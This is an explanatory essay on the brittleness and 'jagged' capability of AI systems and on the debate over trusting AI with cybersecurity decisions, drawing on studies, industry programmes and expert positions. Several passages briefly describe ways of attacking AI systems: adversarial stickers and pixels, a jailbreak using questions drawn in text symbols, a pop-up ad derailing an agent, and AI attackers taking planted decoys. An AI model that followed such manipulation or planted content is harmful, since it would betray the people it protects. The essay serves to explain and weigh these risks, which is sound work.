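# The brittleness of AI systems and whether they can be trusted with cybersecurity

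## What brittleness is and how it differs from weak average performance

In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones, and got the wrong answer, "odd". The same model can write code that simulates complex fluid flows.

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if it otherwise performs well but fails abruptly and badly after a small change to its input or on a case that a person finds easy. Brittleness matters for cybersecurity because AI systems now search software for flaws and sort warnings from monitoring tools, and attackers look for inputs that make these systems fail.

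In Sato's test, the prompts demanded the answer without intermediate working, and the model had no calculator or other tool. Most people don't use it that way. But when Sato tried the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons step by step before it answers, through the ordinary web interface that January, it also often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced.

### What does not count as brittle

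A system with low accuracy is weak, which is different from being brittle. The smallest model in Sato's study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, got 55% of multiplications up to 99 × 99 right and answered 2 for 1 × 1. Anyone who used it for five minutes would know not to trust it with accounts.

Brittleness also differs from random error. A barcode scanner with random error might misread one item in fifty, whatever the product, and a second scan would usually correct the mistake. A brittle scanner would read nearly everything perfectly but misread one brand of soup every time.

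In *The Surprising Brittleness of AI*, Cummings defines brittleness as an algorithm's inability to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. A small disturbance is enough to push the input outside them. When snow covers part of a lane marking or a branch hides part of a traffic sign, a driverless car's vision system can fail to recognise what any human driver still sees. These failures come without the warning that gradual decline gives. When a camera loses detail as fog thickens, a driver watching the picture get worse can slow down.

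The small change can be in the wording. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this than on the originals.

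Nobody set out to cause these failures, but an opponent can cause one deliberately. Cummings cites a 2017 experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a vision algorithm read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. An input that an opponent has chosen or altered to make a model fail is called an *adversarial example*. Sato stresses that the failures he reports are different because they came from short, natural questions that could arise in ordinary use.

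It is not always clear whether an error counts as brittleness. GPT-5.2 also computed 127 × 82 as 10,314, when the product is 10,414. Many people would make the same mistake without paper, and one error on a moderately hard multiplication could equally be the start of a gradual decline in accuracy as problems get harder. The error on the five-character string is a better example of brittleness.

### Two kinds of accuracy

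The usual score for an AI system is its average-case accuracy, the share of cases it gets right when the cases come from ordinary use or from a test set. Write $x$ for an input, $p(x)$ for the probability that this input turns up, and $f(x)$ for the system's answer to it. Let $t(x, y)$ equal 1 if $y$ is a correct answer to $x$, and 0 if it is not. Average-case accuracy is then

$$A = \sum_x p(x)\, t(x, f(x)).$$

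The sign $\sum_x$ means adding up over all possible inputs. Each input contributes its probability if the system gets it right and nothing otherwise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give this formula as the classical way to evaluate a model and point out that it takes $p$ as fixed in advance.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs on which the system stays correct under every allowed change. Let $C(x)$ be the set of all inputs that the allowed changes can make out of $x$, with $x$ itself among them. For a program under inspection, the allowed changes might be new names for its variables, which leave what the program does untouched; this is a *meaning-preserving change*. Then

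$$W = \sum_x p(x)\, \min_{x' \in C(x)} t(x', f(x')).$$

The $\min$ is the lowest value of $t$ in $C(x)$, which is 1 if the system answers every version correctly and 0 if it gets even one wrong. So $W$ can never be higher than $A$. $W$ also has no meaning until we specify which changes $C$ allows. If $C$ allows none, $W$ equals $A$, but if it allows any input to turn into any other, a single error on any input makes $W$ zero.

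A test set gives a good estimate of $A$. If a system gets 98% of 1,000 cases drawn at random from ordinary use right, the 95% confidence interval for its true average extends about one percentage point either side of that figure. $W$ is harder to estimate because the system must handle every variant of an input correctly. For example, a program with 20 variable names, each with two possible spellings, has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, versions. If exactly one of them fools the detector, the program counts as a failure in $W$, but a tester who tries 1,000 versions at random has only about one chance in a thousand of finding it. A search that finds no failure therefore gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Testing on randomly altered inputs and reporting the mean does not solve this, because the result is still an average, over a different distribution.

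Small problems have few enough instances to test them all. Sato does this to measure what he calls the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model solves every instance. GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 15,876 multiplications of two numbers from 1 to 126 but made an error at 127, so its horizon for multiplication is 126. Its horizon for telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones is four characters.

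The horizon can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. Two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both scored 98.6% on multiplications up to 99 × 99, which leaves roughly 137 wrong answers each. The smaller one made no errors up to 33, and the larger made none up to 42. The two measures can also rank models differently. The 3-billion model beat the 1.5-billion model on accuracy, 79.3% to 75.9%, but made its first mistake after 15 instead of after 20. However, the horizon is unstable, because a single chance mistake or a change in the wording of the request can lower it a lot. Qwen2.5-14B had a horizon of 26 with one prompt and 43 with another. Sato concludes that problems inside the horizon are safer but not guaranteed safe. Exhaustive checks of this kind are also mostly infeasible for security work, because nobody can list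 all programs or all network traffic up to a useful size.

### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose two detectors each catch 98% of the attacks in a test of 10,000, so each misses 200. The attacks fall into 50 families of 200, where a family is a group of attacks that work in the same way. The first detector's misses are scattered, with about four in every family. The second has a blind spot, catching every attack in 49 families and none in the last.

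| Attacks that arrive | Scattered misses | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in the test | 98% caught | 98% caught |
| Half from the blind-spot family | 98% caught | 50% caught |
| All from the blind-spot family | 98% caught | 0% caught |

Scores on ordinary traffic with the same mix as the test don't distinguish the two detectors, but an opponent who knows the family can tell them apart. The overall catch rate is a weighted average of the detector's catch rates in each family, where the weights are each family's share of attacks. The test fixes each share at 2%, but an opponent can raise one to 100%, and the overall score doesn't measure how well the detector would do then.

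A breakdown by family would expose the blind spot, but only if the tester had thought of that family and labelled the cases. A learned system's weaknesses may not match the categories people use to sort attacks. An opponent then has to search for them, and sometimes succeeds. Amateurs, for example, have beaten Go programs that were stronger than any professional.

The detector with scattered misses is still unsafe. If its misses are independent, an opponent who can make 50 versions of one attack has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, about 64%, of getting at least one through. With those 50 versions as the allowed changes in the formula for $W$, the detector's worst-case accuracy is 36%, far below 98%. But most of those attempts fail and set off an alarm, so the defender has dozens of chances to notice the attack. An opponent who uses the blind spot succeeds on the first attempt without setting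 off an alarm.

The blind-spot detector catches more attacks than its rival as long as the attack family it handles badly stays below 2% of all attacks. Someone who picks a detector by its record on past traffic, before any opponent has adapted, could reasonably pick the wrong one.

### Where the words come from

In the 1980s, AI researchers already described expert systems as brittle. These were programs in which engineers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, said that they often performed very impressively in their own domains, but called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

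McCarthy's main case was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Used as intended, it outscored practising physicians and matched experts in bacterial diseases. But when a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but McCarthy explains in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same text, that the damaged intestines lose fluid, which is likely to kill the patient first. MYCIN's rules led from symptoms and test results to a treatment. They contained no concept of death and did not predict what would happen to the patient.

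MYCIN also failed on bacteria that doctors identified after it was built, but there it returned "unrecognized response", so the doctor could see the limitation, whereas the cholera advice looked like all its other advice. McCarthy supposed that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea anyway, in which case the user supplied the common sense.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, traced brittleness to problems that a program's builders had not foreseen. They observed that people whose expertise runs out fall back on general knowledge and on analogies with other fields. They set out to let programs do the same by building a vast store of facts about the world by hand over the coming decade. Language models have since absorbed an enormous amount of general knowledge from text, without hand-written rules, but they still fail in this way, so a lack of facts cannot be the only cause.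 The glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* covers old and new cases in one entry and lists different causes for them, namely a restricted domain, designers' unnoticed assumptions, and, for systems that learn, a limited range of training data.

The newer phrase is "jagged intelligence", which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted on 25 July 2024 to describe how the best language models solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with some very dumb ones. His example was a model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, shows that a similar image had appeared earlier. Three minutes after Karpathy's post, the management scholar Ethan Mollick replied with a link to a 2023 paper he had written with Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others, which described a "jagged technological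 frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks of seemingly similar difficulty that it cannot do. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, quotes Karpathy's remark that "it's not always obvious which is which" among the tasks models do well and badly, the part of his account that matters most for anyone who has to rely on such a system.

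*Jagged capability* is ability that is high on some tasks and low on others that look similar or easier to a person. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly and cannot write a sentence, but nobody calls it jagged, because nobody expects a device that multiplies to write. Jaggedness describes a profile across many tasks, while brittleness describes what happens at or very near a particular input. A jagged system will tend to look brittle to its users because it fails where they had no reason to expect failure.

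The phrase has since entered official language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science on which more than 30 countries and international organisations advised, uses "jagged" for systems that excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Its example of success is the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, where models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems and reached gold-medal scores. Its examples of weakness are counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. A pop-up advertisement on a website could cause an *agent*, a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, to fail the whole task. Some of the unevenness is unrelated to difficulty. In one study the report cites, models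 correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The survey's evidence dates from before December 2025, and some of the examples will have aged, although new ones keep appearing, such as failures on the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict performance in real conditions. Part of the reason is that the training data may have included the test questions. The published figure can therefore be too high even as an estimate of the average, which is a separate problem from the one with $W$.

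### Why people misjudge such systems

A person who can integrate a difficult function can almost certainly add fractions. This kind of inference is so dependable among humans that job interviews and exams rely on it, testing hard skills and assuming the easier ones. According to the Yale Review's essay, one kind of human skill can often predict similar skills, but this is not true of AI.

Vafa and colleagues measured how people draw such inferences. They showed participants how a language model had answered one question, asked whether this changed their estimate of its chances on another, and collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 sets of tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a computer model to predict. The researchers then simulated users who choose tasks for a model based on these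 beliefs. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people gave them, because a short exchange had made people overconfident.

An example from the same paper shows how a more capable model can produce more errors. Two models both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who has tried the narrow model gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who has seen the more capable model solve a multivariable problem assumes that it can do all mathematics. If that user then sends it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong. These errors appear because the user has changed $p$, the mix of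 inputs, even though nothing in $t$ has got worse. The opponent in the example of the two detectors also changes $p$.

People also seem to expect machines to perform more evenly across different types of problem than other people do. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 participants answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, in sets of 12. Participants also estimated how either another person or an AI system had done on each set. Without feedback, they rated the other person 0.8 points above themselves and the AI 3.0 points above themselves. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from one type of problem to another. The researchers had matched the AI systems to the human players topic by topic, so there was no real difference. After 16 sets with feedback, participants still rated the more accurate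 AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Such beliefs change slowly with experience. In the experiments in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who saw an AI succeed or fail adjusted their estimate of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rules of probability required. Someone whose estimate should have dropped from 90% to 70% would stop at about 80%. People also tend to expect an AI to act as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people's predictions of the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were closer to what humans choose than to what GPT-4o chose.

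The participants in the studies by Vafa and by Kelly came from online survey platforms and judged exam and trivia questions. A security analyst who works with one tool every day may well learn where it fails, at least in ordinary work. Other people underrate what current systems can do because their opinion comes from the silly mistakes of free chatbots. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy now sees these people as one of two camps. The other camp uses the latest models inside a capable *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a budget.

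### Terms from security work

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use. For instance, a program might accept more text than it has room for and overwrite part of its own memory. Someone who finds a vulnerability can show that it is real with a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the flaw. If the program crashes as predicted, it hardly matters how unreliable the finder is in general. Confirming that a program has no flaw is much harder, because it would take something like an exhaustive search, which is out of reach for most software.

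*Alert triage* is the initial decision to close a security alert or pass it on for investigation. A login from an unusual country or a program that contacts an unknown server may trigger an alert, and most alerts turn out to be harmless. A *false positive* is a harmless case that the system flags as dangerous, and a *false negative* is a dangerous case that it treats as harmless.

Average accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms alike, which can make it nearly worthless in triage. If 10,000 alerts arrive in a day and 20 of them are real attacks, a system that closes every alert unread is 99.8% accurate but misses every attack. A system that wrongly flags just 2% of the harmless alerts sends analysts about 200 false alarms along with any attacks it finds, and tired analysts start to close alerts without reading them. Security teams therefore want the two error rates separately.

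Even separate rates are averages. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The other 23% were false negatives, and an attacker would want to know whether they were spread across all kinds of flaw or were mostly of one kind.

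## Three views on trusting AI with security work

An AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities can be worth running even if nobody knows which ones it misses. It is harder to say whether a company should let that agent declare a program safe, close an alert or disconnect a server. Some researchers would not let AI make these decisions because nobody can predict when it will fail. AI companies and many of their customers answer that AI already does security work faster than people can, that attackers use it too, and that holding back leaves flaws unfixed. Others would judge the model together with the tests, permissions and people around it, since those determine whether an error does any harm.

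### Withholding the decisions

Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, takes the strictest position. In her 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, she argues that nobody should use generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, to control or guide a weapon. She extends this to every safety-critical system, meaning any that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death. Although she does not discuss cybersecurity, her definition would plausibly cover software that guards a hospital network or a power grid, but not an office spam filter.

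She worries most that nobody can tell in advance when a model will hallucinate, or make up all or part of an answer. She thinks developers cannot eliminate hallucinations but might learn which conditions make them likely, and therefore where to put safeguards. For example, if manufacturers learned that shadows in tunnels made self-driving cars detect obstacles that aren't there, they could fit brighter headlights.

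Cummings sorts the reasoning that a job demands into four levels: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. A drone's autopilot uses skill to keep it level and follows stored rules about where to fly and what to photograph. When no rule fits, the drone needs knowledge to work out a new plan, and when many of the facts are also uncertain, it needs expertise. Cummings thinks that older kinds of AI handle skills and rules well, but that generative AI has neither knowledge nor expertise in this sense. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, its remote operators could not step in because of the time delay, and the US Air Force lost it. Intruders on a computer network also try to create situations that the defender's rules do not cover.

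Human supervision does not reassure her much. Operators overloaded by many false reports under time pressure tend to follow the machine's recommendation without question, which psychologists call automation bias.

Much of Cummings's evidence is old, including tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, planned successfully in about 12% of attempts. Newer models do far better on many tests, but nobody can predict from a higher average when the next failure will come, so this progress does not meet her condition. She concedes that AI cannot mature without real-world exposure, and proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and physical test ranges for AI. The US Office of Naval Research partly funded the paper, and Cummings has advised the data company Palantir on privacy and civil liberties.

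In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but for AI-enabled weapons in general she recommends strict governance and testing "rather than outright bans". In her older essay on brittleness, she also warned that demanding perfection could deprive society of some of the technology's benefits.

Other researchers object to the lack of guarantees. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, argues that even the most capable models cannot be trusted to work unsupervised where failures would cause harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) rejects the argument that competition leaves no choice. It argues that technologists use the idea of an AI arms race with China to justify discarding established safety thresholds, and that nobody has substantiated the advantage they promise.

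Some security professionals take a similar view. In SecurityWeek's *Should We Trust AI?* (mid-2025), Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI compares an agent to a clever intern, blindfolded and unsupervised, who holds the keys to a company's live systems. He would let agents act alone only in narrow, sealed-off settings, and would use them to support human judgment, never to replace it. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, says you need to be at least as smart as whatever you manage. He loses trust when agents carry out complex tasks without a person involved. The physicist Neil Johnson points out that developers keep whatever works and build on it, so their successes reveal little about when a model will go wrong.

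Attackers make the unpredictability worse. Cummings's older essay mentions researchers who made a vision algorithm mislabel an object by changing a single pixel. SecurityWeek adds that when a model makes an error, observers may not know whether the model failed on its own or an attacker caused it.

Published advice has been cautious too. According to Daily AI Bites (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand told organisations in May 2026 to assume that AI agents will behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. In October, Cawley (2026), in *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*, advised readers not to give AI full control of their systems yet.

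### Using AI now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants defenders to have the strongest AI before attackers do. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unavailable to the public, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic described this as giving defenders "a head start".

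About 50 organisations took part at first, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic kept the model from the general public because, it admitted in the same post, neither it nor any other developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In October it made Glasswing part of a wider programme with three tiers. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the lowest tier covers defensive work such as malware analysis, and the next adds authorised attacks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the few organisations in the top tier, which test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

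Anthropic argues for speed because if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so a flaw that defenders leave alone won't stay secret for long. In November, it cut its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. Software makers will have that long to produce a fix before Anthropic makes the flaw public, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* gives Anthropic's reasons. The old deadlines assumed that fixes move at human speed and that other people were unlikely to find the same bug, and Anthropic says that "neither assumption holds today". In January 2028, Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, will also reduce its deadline to 30 days.

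CNA reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical in severity. The partner figure comes from just 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, and Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher. All these counts come from Anthropic and its partners.

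Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects what several firms said after using Mythos. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. Cloudflare noted that the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped the company decide which minor bugs to fix. Amazon Web Services found ways to strengthen code even in some of its best-tested environments. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare sell security products, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

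Epoch AI, a research institute that sells no security products, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code or input that uses the flaw in an attack. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so heavier spending alone might explain the jump in discoveries. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably fewer false positives and better judgement of severity, which save reviewers time. This assessment weakens the case that one restricted model changed everything, but supports the broader claim that AI already does useful security work.

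Rapid adoption also has supporters with no commercial interest in it. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. They conclude that failing to adopt AI defences would leave mission-critical infrastructure exposed to autonomous attacks.

In October 2026, two groups used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that people had raised the possibility of such attacks in 2004, but researchers could not reproduce a working one. Details of the new flaws leaked before a patch was ready, and attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions while volunteers did much of the repair work. The case supports Anthropic's claim that old flaws are now within reach, but it also shows that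 a discovery can help attackers if the fix comes late.

Glasswing has the same difficulty. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counts 37,966 findings that Anthropic itself had reported by November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Only 217 of them were marked "fixed". Punto Informatico reports totals of more than 9,300 patches and over 135,000 vulnerabilities. The two counts seem to cover different sets of flaws, but in both, fixes lag far behind discoveries. An earlier Anthropic report, which longform.social quotes, acknowledged that flaws are easier to find than to fix and called this "a major challenge for cybersecurity". *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks Congress to fund fixes for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

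Anthropic profits if people accept its argument. It sells the models, its access tiers require subscriptions, and after Glasswing's early results it released a product called Claude Security to business customers.

### Trusting the whole arrangement

Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a system that finds and repairs software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), he writes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.

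Fort divides the work into scanning a large codebase for suspicious places, detecting the flaw, checking that it is real and serious, writing a patch, and, for some users, writing an exploit. A model can be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at another. In AISLE's tests, the ranking of models changed from task to task, and small, cheap models recovered much of the analysis that Anthropic had showcased. Fort concludes that defenders can run cheap models over all their code, because many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one excellent model that has to guess where to look.

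That plan depends on how false positives are handled. As with security alerts, harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a low error rate can hide the real flaws among false reports. Fort acknowledges this problem. After a reader pointed out that one small model still reported a flaw in code that developers had already corrected, he ran more tests and found that most of the models made the same mistake. He took this as evidence that the system around a model has to catch its errors. He says the measure that matters for AISLE is whether the software's maintainers accept its reports and patches.

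Fort gave the models the relevant function, often with hints, so the tests do not show that small models could find the same flaws in a full codebase. He acknowledges this and adds that Mythos is almost certainly outstanding. His conclusion also benefits AISLE, which would have less to sell if the model alone were enough.

Fort's argument is mostly about where capability comes from. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders ask what kind of errors the surrounding system has to catch. They start with safeguards against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments to make sure none are left inside the patient.

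These safeguards work because human mistakes follow patterns. People tend to err at the edge of what they know, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They make more errors when they are tired or distracted, and they often say so when they don't know enough. According to Schneier and Sanders, language models make errors that are seemingly random and don't cluster around particular topics, and they state wrong answers as confidently as right ones. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats. A business that uses one therefore has to check not only that it understands what makes a product profitable, but also that it won't make mistakes about basic concepts such as money.

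Where an AI system is likely to fail affects how a security team should review its work. A senior analyst who checks a junior colleague's work can concentrate on the unusual alerts and skim the routine ones. If an AI system is just as likely to fail on a routine alert as on an unusual one, an analyst who reviews its work the same way will miss errors.

Schneier and Sanders suggest two lines of research. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising incomprehensible errors more heavily, so that existing safeguards would catch more of them. They could also build new safeguards for machines. For example, users can ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which a person would object to.

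Repetition works well on scattered errors. Suppose a model misjudges a file 10% of the time, and that errors in five separate answers are independent. The probability that at least three of the five are wrong is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{5-k}\approx 0.009,$$

or less than 1%. But if something about a particular file fools the model however the user words the question, all five answers will be wrong. Fort's tests suggest that this can happen. Three of his models flagged the corrected code in all three runs, although he repeated the question without rewording it. So errors that look random to a person may still follow a pattern.

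Schneier and Sanders also see similarities between human and AI errors. Small changes in wording affect people's answers to opinion polls too, and some tricks that make models break their rules resemble those that fraudsters use on people. Other tricks would not fool a person. For example, one group found that a model would answer dangerous questions drawn with text symbols. Schneier and Sanders conclude that people should confine AI decision-making to uses that suit its actual abilities, while considering the consequences of its mistakes. They do not list which security decisions would qualify.

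Zheng Li of Ansen Technology, which sells AI security products, would let AI summarise an alert without approval but have a person approve any step that blocks a critical service or changes a security policy (*AI can accelerate cybersecurity but humans must retain the final decision*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Li expects that the next major incident may involve an AI agent that has valid credentials but makes the wrong decision. Passwords and logins would not stop such an agent, so organisations also have to limit what each agent may do.

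Customers may be moving towards this mixture. Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reports a 20-point drop in the share of organisations that rely solely on AI automation for security testing. The figure comes from a survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration testing and so has an interest in the result.

Critics doubt that human oversight will work. SecurityWeek's article says it is a contradiction in terms to have people oversee a system designed to run automatically, and predicts that commercial pressure will lead people to take shortcuts. In a related argument about weapons, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that a model too unreliable to act alone is also too unreliable to advise a person, because automation bias will lead that person to follow its advice.

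### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether failures on easy tasks fade as models improve. If they do, a ban makes less sense each year. Fort mentions a short code-reading exercise that most of Anthropic's older models failed and that its Opus 4.6 passes. But he thinks the exercise was almost certainly in the training data of large models, so passing it is weak evidence that a model will get the next easy question right. Cummings does not expect hallucinations to disappear. Errors could also become much rarer while the remaining ones stay just as hard to predict, which would satisfy people who compare AI with an overworked human team, but not Cummings.

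People also disagree about whether opponents can exploit these failures in practice. Some of the clearest evidence comes from defenders tricking AI attackers. The Straits Times reports that when the security company Horizon3 tested 21 AI models as attackers, they fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. In *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, an interview with Kantrowitz that Horizon3 sponsored, the company's chief executive said that models often flagged a decoy as a possible trap and took it anyway. Horizon3 sells security services, and it did not test AI as a defender. But a defender's agent also has to read files that an opponent may have planted.

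People also disagree about whether these failures appear in real security tasks. A model that can't count the ones in a short string may still recognise a dangerous memory error. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, according to VulnCheck. But maintainers can reject a report of a real bug because it is harmless, so the count doesn't show how many reports contained absurd mistakes. The Straits Times describes tests by Ensign InfoSecurity in which all ten AI models broke into a simple system, but at least half struggled to consistently steal login details and move between machines. They may have struggled because these later stages are harder, which would be a lack of skill rather than brittleness.

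Even if the failures persist, they may do little harm when someone catches them in time, and how much time there is depends on the task. A maintainer can leave a doubtful bug report for a few days and lose only the time it takes to read. An agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital server at night does its damage before anyone reviews the decision. But if the agent waits for approval, an attacker who needs only minutes may finish first. Anthropic and the National Academies put more weight on the danger of delay, while Cummings and Khlaaf doubt that a hurried reviewer would notice the error. Goldfarb (2026) warns in *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?* that teams that rely too much on AI could, over time, lose the critical thinking they need in situations no playbook covers, which are also where Cummings expects AI to fail.

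## Whether failures on easy tasks disappear as models improve

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. The car wash is 50 metres away and you want your car washed, so should you walk or drive? In the original post, all four chat assistants recommended walking, which is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five gave the right answer every time.

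Many newer models answer "drive". They may be taking into account that the car must be there, or they may only be recommending driving more often. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that can distinguish these two explanations.

### How distance changes the answer

They began with seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With such models, researchers can read off how probable each answer is instead of just seeing which one comes out. For a car wash at distance $d$, they computed the score

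$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score means the model gives walking a higher probability than driving. At a score of 3, walking is about 20 times as probable. The researchers varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be below zero and would stay about the same at every distance. None of the seven behaved like that. Their car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as their coffee-shop scores (the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.97), but from a lower starting point. Roughly,

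$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a negative number that differs from model to model. So the need for the car shifted the answer towards driving without deciding it.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is typical. At 10 metres it scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so even for the car wash it rated walking more than 100 times as probable as driving. It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so needing the car had much the same effect as making the trip a bit longer.

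Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six phrasings of the question. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six. But its score fell with distance, as the others' did. Its preference for walking was already weak, with a score of 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to take it below zero, where it favoured driving. Its correct answer therefore doesn't show that it recognised the car needs to be at the car wash.

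The models in this test had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and they were smaller than the leading commercial models. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test that needs only a model's answers.

### Right for the wrong reason

This test, CORE-100, contains 100 pairs of nearly identical everyday scenarios in which a hidden constraint applies to only one of the two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right answer because a couch is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the best action in both versions. In July 2026 they gave the scenarios to ten models, seven times each.

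Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the constrained action, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ how often it chooses that action after the researchers have removed the constraint. *Selectivity* is the difference,

$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always gets both versions right scores 1. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, although it would pass a test with only car-wash questions.

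| | Chooses it when the constraint applies | Chooses it when the constraint is gone | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
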